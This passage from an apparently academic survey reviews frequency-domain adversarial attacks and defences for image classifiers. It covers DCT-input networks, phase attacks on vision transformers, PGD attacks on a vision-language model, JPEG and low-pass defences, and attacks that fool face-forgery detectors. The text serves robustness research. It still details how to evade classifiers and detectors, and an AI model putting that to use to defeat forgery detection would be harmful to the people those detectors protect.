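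Image resolution may explain the difference between the datasets. A pattern with 14 cycles across the picture is nearly the finest that an image 32 pixels wide can carry, but it falls in the lowest eighth of the frequency range of an image 224 pixels wide. The same feature of an object could thus count as high-frequency in one dataset and low-frequency in the other. Maiya and colleagues think the data matter more than resolution, since they saw similar behaviour with other image sizes, other architectures and Euclidean attacks.

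They also found that low-frequency perturbations within the budget were imperceptible on the larger images, which weakens the argument that an attacker must avoid low frequencies to stay unnoticed.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

To compare architectures, Chen and colleagues ran a low-pass filter over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and gradually widened it. With only the lowest frequencies, four kinds of convolutional network were as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. As the filter let in higher frequencies, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero. The harmful part of the perturbation was thus in the middle and high frequencies.

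For three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B), a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points appeared while the filter still passed only low frequencies. The perturbations came from PGD with a budget of 8/255. Other attacks and datasets gave similar patterns.

Chen and colleagues confirmed part of this by combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one, and vice versa. The attack's middle and high frequencies caused the errors in an ordinary ResNet-18, but its low and middle frequencies caused them in an adversarially trained copy.

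They conclude that simply filtering out the harmful frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. The experiment doesn't support this, because even the best filter left accuracy at about 40%, and the attacker had not taken the filter into account.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that ordinary attacks make transformers look too robust. If pixel attacks tend to alter high frequencies, they suit convolutional networks better. Kim and colleagues therefore wrote an attack that can change an image's pixels, its magnitudes $M$ or its phases $\phi$:

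$$X' = \mathcal F^{-1}\left(M\,\delta_{\text{mag}}\; e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\right)+\delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

Each attack optimises one of the three perturbations, balancing the classification loss against the squared distance from the original image. The attack sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, so Kim and colleagues compare networks at equal peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure that is higher for fainter changes. Changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a PSNR of 30 decibels, and changing each by one grey level gives 48.

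The tested networks were trained on ImageNet. The pixel attack was strongest against two ResNets, and the phase attack against two sizes of ViT and Swin-B. DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet, probably because it was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network. A version trained without this imitation was most vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed on most images, the transformers were less robust than the ResNets to the magnitude and phase attacks. This ranking no longer held for very faint perturbations, above about 45 to 50 decibels.

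The phase attack distorted mainly high frequencies when its target was ResNet50, and mainly low frequencies when its target was a transformer. Rotating a coefficient $F$ by an angle $\theta$ moves it by $2|F|\sin(\theta/2)$, so a phase attack can make its largest changes at low frequencies, where the image's coefficients are largest. The attack on ResNet50 still distorted mainly high frequencies, so the difference between targets is more informative than the low-frequency distortion alone.

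Kim and colleagues then confined the phase attack to a low or a high band. Against ViT-B, attacking the whole spectrum was most effective and attacking the high band alone was least effective. Attacking the high band alone was more effective than attacking the whole spectrum against ResNet50, however. The optimiser evidently failed to find the best perturbations there, since an attack on the whole spectrum can use every perturbation available to an attack on one band. The comparison between bands therefore partly reflects how easy each one is to search.

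To explain why phase attacks succeed, Kim and colleagues swapped phases between images, as Oppenheim and Lim had done. ViT-B gave the label of the image that supplied the phase in 33.9% of cases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet50. Neither model gave the label of the image that supplied the magnitudes in more than 0.3% of cases.

In another test, they reduced all magnitudes by 90%, and ViT-B still classified 85.6% of the images correctly. This is weaker evidence because multiplying every magnitude by 0.1 just multiplies every pixel by 0.1, so the test shows only that ViT-B can recognise darkened images.

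### Vision-language models

More recent work has extended these measurements to models that answer questions about images. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters, on 400 multiple-choice questions from a collection called SEED-Bench. They used PGD with a budget of 8/255. In the confined versions, they removed the forbidden frequencies after every step:

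| Attack | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the attack changed the model's answer. The success rate is lower, probably because it counts only answers that are wrong after the attack, and some changed answers are right. If so, the success rate should be compared with the model's error rate without any attack, which was about 38% on SEED-Bench.

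With 400 questions, differences of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the two bands were about equally useful to the attacker. Yin and colleagues had predicted something similar for ordinary image classifiers. Their heat map showed errors at almost every frequency, so they expected that an attacker who searched only low frequencies would easily succeed.

Wani and colleagues also tested random noise in each band and report that it changed about half of the answers every time. This is hard to reconcile with a smaller test in the same study, where Gaussian noise changed only 2.9% of the same model's answers to questions from another collection, so the PGD result is more convincing.

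*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) argues that attacks confined to low frequencies are inherently inefficient against CLIP. It approximates CLIP's image encoder as linear, assumes that the most effective perturbations are almost entirely high-frequency, and then shows that keeping the low frequencies consistent conflicts with raising the attacker's loss. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about high frequencies, which comes from measurements of CLIP and may not hold for other models.

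The two results may still be compatible. A low-frequency attack could need a larger perturbation than a high-frequency one and still succeed within a budget of 8/255, which is large for an undefended model. Repeating the experiment of Wani and colleagues with smaller budgets would show whether attacks in one band succeed with smaller perturbations.

### Low-frequency perturbations without much robustness

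In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compared the spectra of perturbations made against an ordinary classifier, an adversarially trained one and one built on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. For the third, they froze the diffusion model and trained a single linear layer to classify images from its internal features. They made the perturbations with 20 steps of PGD, using a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They rescaled each average spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the plots compare the spectra's shapes but not their sizes.

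On CIFAR-10, the perturbations against the diffusion-based classifier had little high-frequency content and resembled those against the adversarially trained classifier. However, the diffusion-based classifier was far less robust than the latter. It withstood attacks with small perturbation budgets better than the ordinary network did, but needed adversarial training to be competitive. The spectrum of the perturbations that fool a network is therefore a poor indicator of its robustness.

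The ordinary ImageNet classifier relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, as Maiya and colleagues would expect. However, it relied more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet classifiers. It was a vision transformer, so its architecture may have contributed as much as the dataset. The ImageNet diffusion model works on compressed images, and the encoder that compresses them probably also affects the spectrum.

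An earlier defence built on frozen diffusion features had a reported accuracy of 46.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. It added random noise to each image before classifying it, and its accuracy fell to 17.3% when Huang, Chen and Lin used an attack that averages over this noise.

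## Measured robustness of networks that take frequency inputs

Researchers can test directly whether a frequency input protects a network by attacking networks with and without one and comparing the results. Few have done this for ordinary image classifiers. Liao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They replaced the first few layers of each of four convolutional networks with the block-wise DCT, so that the remaining layers receive 192 channels of cosine coefficients. The prefix SF, for "spatial frequency", marks the altered versions.

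### Block cosine coefficients under a white-box attack

Liao and colleagues trained both versions of each network, without any defence, on three collections: ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes), CIFAR-10 and Flower102 (102 kinds of flower). They then ran 100 steps of white-box PGD with budgets of 0.003 and 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the ImageNette accuracies, with the results at 0.01 for the other two collections:

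| Network | ImageNette, no attack | ImageNette, 0.003 | ImageNette, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | Flower102, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 78.6% | 60.2% | 21.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| SF-VGG11 | 78.8% | 63.6% | 33.8% | 42.0% | 24.5% |
| ResNet18 | 80.2% | 57.6% | 14.4% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| SF-ResNet18 | 80.8% | 67.2% | 31.4% | 26.4% | 29.7% |
| EfficientNet | 74.0% | 45.4% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
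| SF-EfficientNet | 74.0% | 58.2% | 21.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| DenseNet | 78.2% | 60.2% | 25.6% | 0.8% | 14.8% |
| SF-DenseNet | 78.2% | 61.2% | 28.2% | 18.5% | 32.6% |

The DCT version was more accurate under attack in all 24 comparisons (four networks, three datasets, two attack budgets), with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This is fairly convincing evidence that DCT inputs improve robustness, but not of how much. At a budget of 0.003, the ordinary VGG11 kept about 60% accuracy on ImageNette and CIFAR-10 but 0% on Flower102. DenseNet kept 60.2% on ImageNette and 19.6% on CIFAR-10. These swings suggest that results depend heavily on the individual training run, and Liao and colleagues give one result per network. Nearly all the ImageNette accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 test images, so SF-DenseNet's small leads there could be due to chance.

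The DCT is linear and shouldn't mask gradients, so PGD probably gives a reasonable estimate at these budgets. But the budgets are only 0.8 and 2.6 levels on the 255-level scale, compared with the usual eight, and an 8-bit image file can't store a change of 0.8 levels. Liao and colleagues also didn't run AutoAttack.

Another reason the CIFAR-10 results are hard to compare with those of other studies is that Liao and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 96 by 96, which gives the attacker nine times as many values to change. If the enlargement was smooth, it also left the upper two thirds of the frequency range almost empty in each direction, so a network could ignore those frequencies without losing accuracy.

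Liao and colleagues came closest to the usual budget when they trained both versions of ResNet18 adversarially, with a budget of 0.03:

| Network, on ImageNette | No attack | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 76.2% | 72.2% | 63.4% | 32.0% |
| SF-ResNet18, adversarially trained | 76.2% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 38.0% |

At 0.01, adversarial training raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 49 points, while the DCT had raised it by 17. With adversarial training, the DCT's advantage fell to two points at 0.01 and was six points at 0.03. The six-point lead is more encouraging, but it is only borderline evidence because it comes from 500 test images and one training run.

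### A coarse copy of the image

The DCT networks have fewer layers than the originals, and this alone could affect their robustness. To isolate the input layer, Liao and colleagues built a version of SF-ResNet18 whose first layer has the same shape as the DCT layer but learns its 192 filters. They then replaced some of the learned filters with cosine filters, usually starting from the lowest frequency:

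| Cosine filters among the 192 | No attack | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 47.2% | 5.8% |
| 3 lowest | 79.4% | 65.8% | 26.4% |
| 12 lowest | 78.6% | 65.6% | 26.8% |
| 48 lowest | 78.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| 48 highest | not given | 54.4% | 10.1% |
| All 192 | 80.8% | 67.2% | 31.2% |

The three lowest-frequency filters account for most of the difference. Liao and colleagues order the filters by frequency and keep the three colours of each frequency together, so these three filters all have frequency zero, and each returns the block averages for one colour. Together they turn a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels into a colour thumbnail of 32 by 32.

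Adding this thumbnail accounts for 18.6 of the 20.0 points gained at a budget of 0.003 and 20.6 of the 25.4 points gained at 0.01. The other 189 cosine filters add only 1.4 and 4.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a coarse copy of the image, which a designer could produce without a frequency transform.

Averaging probably helps because small changes to the pixels cancel unless they all go the same way. Suppose a filter has 64 weights of equal size $w$, and the attacker's budget is $\varepsilon$:

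- If all the weights are positive, a uniform block of grey level $g$ produces an output of $64wg$. The attacker can change this by $64w\varepsilon$.
- If the signs are random, the positive and negative weights mostly cancel, and the same block typically produces only about $8wg$. But the attacker can still change the output by $64w\varepsilon$, by matching each pixel's change to the sign of its weight.

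The perturbation is about eight times as strong relative to the signal when the signs are random. Trainable filters start out random and may keep some of this weakness after training.

The same reasoning suggests that the protection won't last at larger budgets. A network that used only the thumbnail would receive 3,072 values, and the attacker could move each by $\varepsilon$. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is in the same position, and PGD fools it on nearly every image at 8/255. Liao and colleagues did not test a network that used only the thumbnail, nor did they test any network without adversarial training at 8/255.

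The comparison with learned filters also overstates the DCT's benefit. At 0.01, the network with a trainable 8-by-8 layer kept 5.8% accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet18 kept 14.4%. Training seems to find poor filters of this size, as Gueguen and colleagues also saw when they measured accuracy on clean images. Blending the learned filters with the cosine filters at a ratio of three to one raised accuracy to 21.2%.

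Another experiment gives a hint of how the attack adapts. Liao and colleagues rebuilt clean and attacked images either from the block averages alone or from all the other coefficients:

| Test images | SF-ResNet18 | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| Block averages, clean | 54.6% | 49% |
| Block averages, attacked | 39.9% | 45.2% |
| Remaining detail, clean | 25.8% | 42.9% |
| Remaining detail, attacked | 20.3% | 14.3% |

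They conclude that the harm comes mostly from high frequencies in both networks, because both do worse on attacked detail than on attacked averages. But SF-ResNet18 already did badly on clean detail. The attack lowered its score from the clean level by 14.7 points on the averages and 5.5 on the detail. The network with learned filters lost only 3.8 points on the averages and 28.6 on the detail. PGD evidently put more of its harmful changes in coarse structure when a network relied more on it.

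At least one of these figures is probably a copying error. Liao and colleagues list an accuracy of 47.2% for SF-ResNet18 on the complete attacked images, but the network scored about 31% at the same budget elsewhere, and 47.2% is also the other network's accuracy at 0.003.

### Attacks limited by coefficient, and attacks from other networks

Liao and colleagues also ran PGD with a limit on the change to each cosine coefficient instead of each pixel. On ImageNette, SF-ResNet18's accuracy fell to 5.6% at a coefficient budget of 0.003 and to 0.0% at 0.01. The ordinary networks did no better, with at most 0.6% at the smaller budget. The DCT networks were most robust on Flower102, where SF-DenseNet kept 49.5% accuracy at 0.003 but fell to 5.6% at 0.01.

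Liao and colleagues reply that these attacks are visible and easy to detect, because even the smaller budget allows large pixel changes (up to 31 grey levels, by their calculation) and the attacked images show a periodic pattern. This is a fair objection to comparing the two kinds of attack at the same numerical budget, a problem Kim and colleagues avoided by matching image quality. But it doesn't show that the DCT networks are robust, since they still failed against these larger perturbations.

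To detect attacked images, Liao and colleagues counted how many of an image's coefficients fall into each of five ranges and gave the counts to a decision tree. They report that the tree identified attacked images with 100% accuracy, including those from pixel attacks. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the tree and tries to keep the counts normal.

The transfer results look much better for the DCT networks. Liao and colleagues made adversarial examples for VGG11 or SF-VGG11 and tried them on the other ImageNette networks, with budgets of up to 0.3, or 77 grey levels:

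| Target | From VGG11, 0.1 | From VGG11, 0.3 | From SF-VGG11, 0.1 | From SF-VGG11, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 52.2% | 16.0% | 69.2% | 14.6% |
| SF-ResNet18 | 72.2% | 31.2% | 73.8% | 38.2% |
| EfficientNet | 63.6% | 16.8% | 72.8% | 41.2% |
| SF-EfficientNet | 65.8% | 19.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| DenseNet | 60.8% | 11.8% | 68.6% | 17.4% |
| SF-DenseNet | 72.8% | 40.8% | 72.0% | 58.4% |

The DCT networks did better in every case but one (EfficientNet beat SF-EfficientNet at 0.1 on images from SF-VGG11). Liao and colleagues infer that an attacker would have to guess the architecture of a DCT network to fool it. This inference seems too strong because they built each attack on a single network. An attacker could train several DCT networks and look for perturbations that fool all of them.

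Robustness also depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge of the model. SF-ResNet18 kept at least 72% accuracy on transferred adversarial images at a budget of 0.1, but only 31.4% under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.01.

### Several resolutions at once

If one coarse copy of an image adds some robustness, several might add more. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, shrank each CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarged these copies to the original size and stacked them with the original, giving the network 12 input channels instead of three. The smallest copy can contain at most two cycles across the image. They also added random noise to every copy, shifted the copy by up to three pixels and slightly changed its contrast and colour. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-152 on these inputs, without adversarial training.

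Using the multi-resolution input alone, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 41.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 25.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured this on 128 images at 8/255, with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. For their complete defence, which combines predictions from several layers and several networks, they reported about 72% and 48%. These results would have rivalled or beaten the best adversarially trained models of the time.

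The 41.4% figure probably overstates robustness even against that attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also report CIFAR-10 accuracies of 32.8% and 21.9% after each of the two attacks in the set. The higher number apparently comes from classifying the attacked images again with fresh noise, which corrects some of the errors. The robustness also appeared only with a small learning rate, and in a training run they tracked, it peaked early and then declined.

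This is the defence whose masked gradients Zhang and colleagues exposed, as described earlier, after retraining it with its published code. With CIFAR-100 included, their results on 100 test images at 8/255 were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive PGD | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Two adaptive attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

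The second adaptive attack starts by allowing perturbations up to three times the permitted size, then gradually shrinks them to that size, which helps it find promising directions. These results are for single networks, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger combinations of networks that produced their best scores.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test for the multi-resolution input alone. The complete defence includes that input and still fell to about 11% accuracy, so the input alone probably does no better. Some robustness remains on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give only 1%. Training noise might explain this, or the attacks might be imperfect.

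Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed to the appearance of the perturbations as evidence of robustness. If an attacker alters an image without limit to make the network classify it as "cat", the image begins to look like a cat, as often happens with robust networks. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some perturbations were recognisable, but the network was still easy to fool. A perturbation's appearance is therefore no better a guide to robustness than its spectrum.

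### Phase-only and magnitude-only classifiers

The phase-only defence of Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues has much higher scores, but against a much weaker attacker. The attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, and can query the classifier and see its class probabilities. Only the pixel order is secret. Most of the attacks are the transfer attacks described earlier, aimed at a group of 50 networks that vote. The lowest accuracy under any of five attacks was:

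| Average largest pixel change | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.6% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 87.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.6% | 45.1% | 36.7% | 26.1% | 15.6% |

Without an attack, the group classifies about 98% of the digits and 48% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacks barely affect it at 0.03, and up to 0.1 most of them do no more harm than random noise. (The budget is an average over images, not a limit on each one.)

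Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues claim that their phase-only defence outperforms adversarial training, for which they quote 44.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.03. But that figure comes from a white-box attack. The test of the phase-only defence was closer to an attack from a separately trained ordinary network, under which the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 86.0% accurate. The phase-only defence is far below that because its clean accuracy is low.

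The fifth attack trains a substitute network on the group's answers to queries. It worked well enough on handwritten digits that Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues added a denoising step to the defence. They report no attack that uses the class probabilities to search for a perturbation directly, as Square Attack does, so the results don't show that the defence is secure even against the attacker they describe.

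The evidence for magnitudes is even weaker. In *Order-Regularized Fourier Features for Spectral Bias and Adversarial Robustness*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Westerbeek (2026) trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on Fourier magnitudes. One version received all frequencies from the start. The other began with a low-pass filter of radius 2, which widened over 20 epochs to 14 for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. Westerbeek hoped that learning low frequencies first would make the classifier more robust.

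The schedule changed what the classifier learned. On CIFAR-10, the average weight in the highest frequency band fell from 0.0182 to 0.0101, and clean accuracy rose from 35.5% to 42.2%. But the schedule did not clearly improve robustness. Under PGD with a budget of 0.05, the gradual version kept 6.2% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 90.6% for a small convolutional network on pixels. On CIFAR-10, every classifier's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

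The two numbers for handwritten digits are not comparable, because Westerbeek attacked the pixels of the convolutional network but the magnitudes of the Fourier classifiers. This has several consequences:

- Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.05 can move an unscaled coefficient by 39, so a limit of 0.05 on each magnitude is much tighter than it looks.
- The attack can change mirror-image frequencies by different amounts, which gives a spectrum that no real image has.
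- Westerbeek describes clipping attacked images to the range from 0 to 1. If the program also clipped the magnitudes, many of which are much larger than 1, this alone would have ruined them.

Each classifier was also trained only once. The thesis therefore doesn't support using magnitude inputs as a defence, but it also can't show how vulnerable they are to pixel changes.

### Pixels combined with frequencies

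The denoiser of Pramanick and colleagues, which joins pixels and wavelet bands, has the highest reported score on CIFAR-10. They trained the denoiser on attacked images, froze it, and then retrained a ResNet-34 on its output. The test budget was 0.05, or about 13 grey levels:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | One gradient-sign step | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, classifier not retrained | 71.7% | 74.8% |
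| Denoiser, classifier retrained | 84.1% | 83.3% |

If these numbers held against a strong attacker, the method would easily beat the best model on RobustBench, which keeps 75.28% accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget of 8/255. There is good reason to doubt them, because accuracy under PGD and under a single-step attack differs by less than a percentage point for the complete defence, and PGD is the weaker attack without retraining. PGD should do much more damage than a single step.

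This pattern would make sense if the attacker targeted only the classifier and the denoiser then cleaned the images. Pramanick and colleagues don't state whether the attacker's gradient passed through the denoiser, and they ran neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack. They never tested the denoiser without its wavelet branch, so how much the frequency input contributed to these scores is unknown.

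For an ordinary image classifier that receives pixels and Fourier channels together, there seems to be no published test with an adaptive attack. The closest evidence comes from detectors of forged faces, some of which use frequency information. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection*, tried to make such detectors accept forged faces as real. They used white-box PGD with a budget of 0.1, or about 26 grey levels, on two collections of forged faces. The attack succeeded on these shares of images:

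| Detector | Information used | DFDC | FaceForensics++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b4 | Pixels | 77.7% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 85.4% | 60.2% |
| Xception | Pixels | 72.3% | 61.6% |
| F3-Net | Includes frequencies | 97.6% | 80.9% |
| LRL | Includes frequencies | 100.0% | 98.7% |

The detectors that use frequencies were easier to fool on both collections, and the frequency information clearly gave them no protection. But this doesn't prove that frequencies made them more vulnerable. A well-tuned attack with such a large budget should fool nearly every undefended network, so PGD was probably much weaker than it could have been against the pixel detectors.

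As with the DCT networks, transfer attacks were much less successful. On DFDC, images made for F3-Net fooled LRL 4.0% of the time, and images made for LRL fooled F3-Net 3.0% of the time. Jia and colleagues also designed an attack that alternates between changing pixels and changing cosine coefficients, but the images it made for pixel detectors fooled F3-Net at most 12.8% of the time.

However, an attacker doesn't need the detector's gradients or a good substitute. *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker sees only the detector's label, "real" or "fake". The attack starts from a real face altered with the help of a face-recognition network, because starting from random noise fails when detectors tend to label noisy faces as fake. It then moves towards the forged face by adding random changes to the cosine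 coefficients, tightening the pixel budget and keeping each change only if the detector still labels the image "real".

With a final budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, this attack, which queries the detector for labels, succeeded every time against F3-Net and M2TR, another detector that uses frequencies. It needed between 13 and 152 queries on average, depending on the detector and the collection, compared with 13 to 283 for pixel detectors. F3-Net had resisted most transferred images even at a budget of 0.1.

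## Low-pass filters, compression and low-frequency attacks

If adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency, designers can filter the high frequencies out of each image and pass the result to an ordinary pixel network instead of one that takes frequency-domain inputs. The filter works best against attackers who don't know about it, since an informed attacker can put the perturbation into the frequencies that remain.

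### Low-pass filters

A low-pass filter that deletes the highest frequency turns the earlier row of four pixels from 10, 12, 10, 12 into 11, 11, 11, 11. The attacked row is already 11, 11, 11, 11 and stays the same, so the classifier receives the same input with or without the attack. But the filter also removes the stripe that the classifier could have used, and it doesn't remove an attack that adds one grey level to every pixel.

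Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a defence that compresses CIFAR-10 images in the frequency domain. A ResNet-18 classified 93.3% of clean images correctly with the compression and 93.6% without it. In a test with VGG-16, the compression kept accuracy as high as 50% against perturbations with a Euclidean length of 0.4 when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker computed gradients through the compression.

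Even the gain against attackers unaware of the defence depended little on frequency. Dziedzic and Krishnan also tried adding random noise, reducing the number of colours and compressing images with singular value decomposition. At the right strength, every method restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The attacks in this comparison searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and such small perturbations are easy to undo.

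The attacker may not need to know which defence the designer chose. Of the six defences Dziedzic and Krishnan tested, frequency compression was the easiest to defeat. They made adversarial images for a network that adds strong random noise to its input, then tried them on the other defences. Frequency compression kept 3.1% accuracy, while every other method kept at least 23%. When the images were made for frequency compression instead, the other defences kept at least 78% accuracy.

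### JPEG compression

JPEG removes signal by rounding each brightness coefficient to a multiple of a step size, which ranges from 5 to 61 in the standard table at quality 75. If the step size is 20, a coefficient of 3 becomes 0, and it still becomes 0 after an attacker adds 4 to it. By Parseval's identity, changing every pixel in a block by $\varepsilon$ grey levels changes its coefficients by a root mean square of $\varepsilon$. Rounding should therefore erase most of a perturbation that changes every pixel by one grey level, but much less of a perturbation of ten.

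In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed the images as JPEGs at quality 75. A perturbation of one grey level lowered the average probability of the original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression raised it back to just over 0.4. Compression hardly helped against perturbations of five and ten grey levels.

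Dziugaite and colleagues also took the changes that JPEG makes to an image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. This did not restore the label, so the direction of the changes mattered as well as their size. Dziedzic and Krishnan found the opposite, probably because their attacks stopped just after the label changed, whereas a gradient-sign attack always uses its full perturbation budget.

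Early researchers were optimistic about such defences. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that JPEG2000, a wavelet-based successor, worked better than JPEG against gradient-sign attacks, and attributed this mainly to the loss of high frequencies. Guo, Rana and colleagues tested JPEG and several other transformations in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017). They attributed the strength of their two best defences to randomness and the lack of a usable gradient, which are also typical causes of gradient masking.

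*Keep It Real* measured how JPEG fares against informed attackers. Its ResNet-50 classified 80.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly without JPEG. With JPEG in front, the accuracies were:

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| PGD, unaware of JPEG | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| PGD through a smooth version of JPEG, 10 steps | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| PGD with gradients from a network that imitates JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% |
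| PGD through a smooth version of JPEG, 400 steps | 0.3% | 0.02% |

JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy by about ten points and gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about the defence. Compressing each image 50 times merely masked the gradient. PGD through all 50 rounds left 67.9% accuracy at 8/255, but images made by PGD through a single round left only 7.1% when tested on the full defence.

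The learned compressor with realistic reconstructions, which had resisted adaptive attacks in the same study, also looks weaker when the attack runs for more steps. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, its accuracy fell from 36.1% after 10 steps to 19.2% after 400, and at 8/255 it fell from 24.4% to 6.5%. Placing the compressor in front of 11 leading adversarially trained networks lowered each network's accuracy at 4/255 by four to six points.

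*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports a possible exception, a compression method that treats frequency bands differently. A 50-step PGD attack with full access to the model succeeded 3.3% of the time against this method and 3% of the time against an adversarially trained network. However, the attack counted as successful only if the network gave one particular wrong label, chosen at random. A low success rate on this measure doesn't imply high robust accuracy, since the adversarially trained network classified only 39.7% of images correctly in a similar test with a budget of four grey levels.

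### Band-limited training

A filter in front of a finished network creates a mismatch, because the network learned from unfiltered images. Dziedzic, Paparrizos and colleagues (2019), in *Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoid this by removing high frequencies inside every convolutional layer, during both training and use. Convolution in pixel space is multiplication in Fourier space, so a layer with input $x$ and filter $y$ can compute

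$$x *_c y = F^{-1}\big((F_x \cdot M_c)\cdot(F_y\cdot M_c)\big)$$

where $F_x$ and $F_y$ are the two spectra, and the mask $M_c$ is 1 up to the cut-off frequency $c$ and 0 above it. The main purpose was to save memory and computation.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 lost little accuracy until the mask removed most of the spectrum. It scored 93.7% with all coefficients, 92.3% with half of them and 85.4% with 15% of them. Accuracy was highest when the cut-off was the same in training and testing.

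The band-limited networks resisted random noise better than ordinary ones. Under attacks that do not use gradients, they also did better in about 70% of cases when the attack added uniform noise and in about 99% when it altered individual pixels. Gradient-based attacks still worked because, according to Dziedzic and colleagues, band-limited convolutions return proper gradients, so the attacker can learn which of the remaining frequencies to change.

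This result is relevant to the argument that networks are vulnerable because they use fine detail. Band-limited networks are a fairer test of that argument than smoothed filters, because they are trained without high frequencies from the start. But they also lack robustness to gradient-based attacks.

### Perturbations confined to one band

All these informed attackers needed the defence's gradient or a substitute for it. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, showed that an attacker can often succeed without either by keeping the perturbation at low frequencies. Like Maiya and colleagues, they use a DCT mask, but they apply it to the perturbation rather than the gradient, so the attack searches only the permitted frequencies. For ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, a low-frequency mask that keeps the lowest 128 by 128 components retains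 $128^2/299^2$, or 18.3%, of the total. Three other masks keep the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen components. If a small search space were enough to help the attacker, all four masks should help.

Only the low-frequency mask did. Sharma and colleagues tested the masks on an undefended network and on the strongest adversarially trained ImageNet network then available. They also tested the four best defences from a 2017 contest at the NeurIPS conference, each of which puts a preprocessor in front of classifiers that include this adversarially trained network:

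- a trained denoiser, which won the contest
- random resizing and padding
- a mixture of shearing, shifting, zooming and rotation
- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel by the median of its neighbourhood

The perturbation budget was 16/255 for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, and 32/255 for targeted attacks, which need a particular one. Against the adversarially trained network, the low-frequency attack outperformed an unrestricted attack when it was targeted or had only one step. With ten steps, the unrestricted untargeted attack already succeeded consistently, so the low-frequency mask did not improve it.

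The preprocessors added almost no protection. Sharma and colleagues made perturbations using only the adversarially trained network, then put each preprocessor in front of it. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones, and just as often with the winning denoiser as without it. They also transferred better from other networks to the defended ones, except when the attacker needed a particular label. The defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one.

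The effect has limits. Against the undefended network, the low-frequency mask beat the other masks but did worse than no mask at all. On CIFAR-10, it also made attacks weaker, even against an adversarially trained network. These are the results of ten-step PGD at 8/255:

| Lowest components kept, per colour | Share of all components | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 54.6% |
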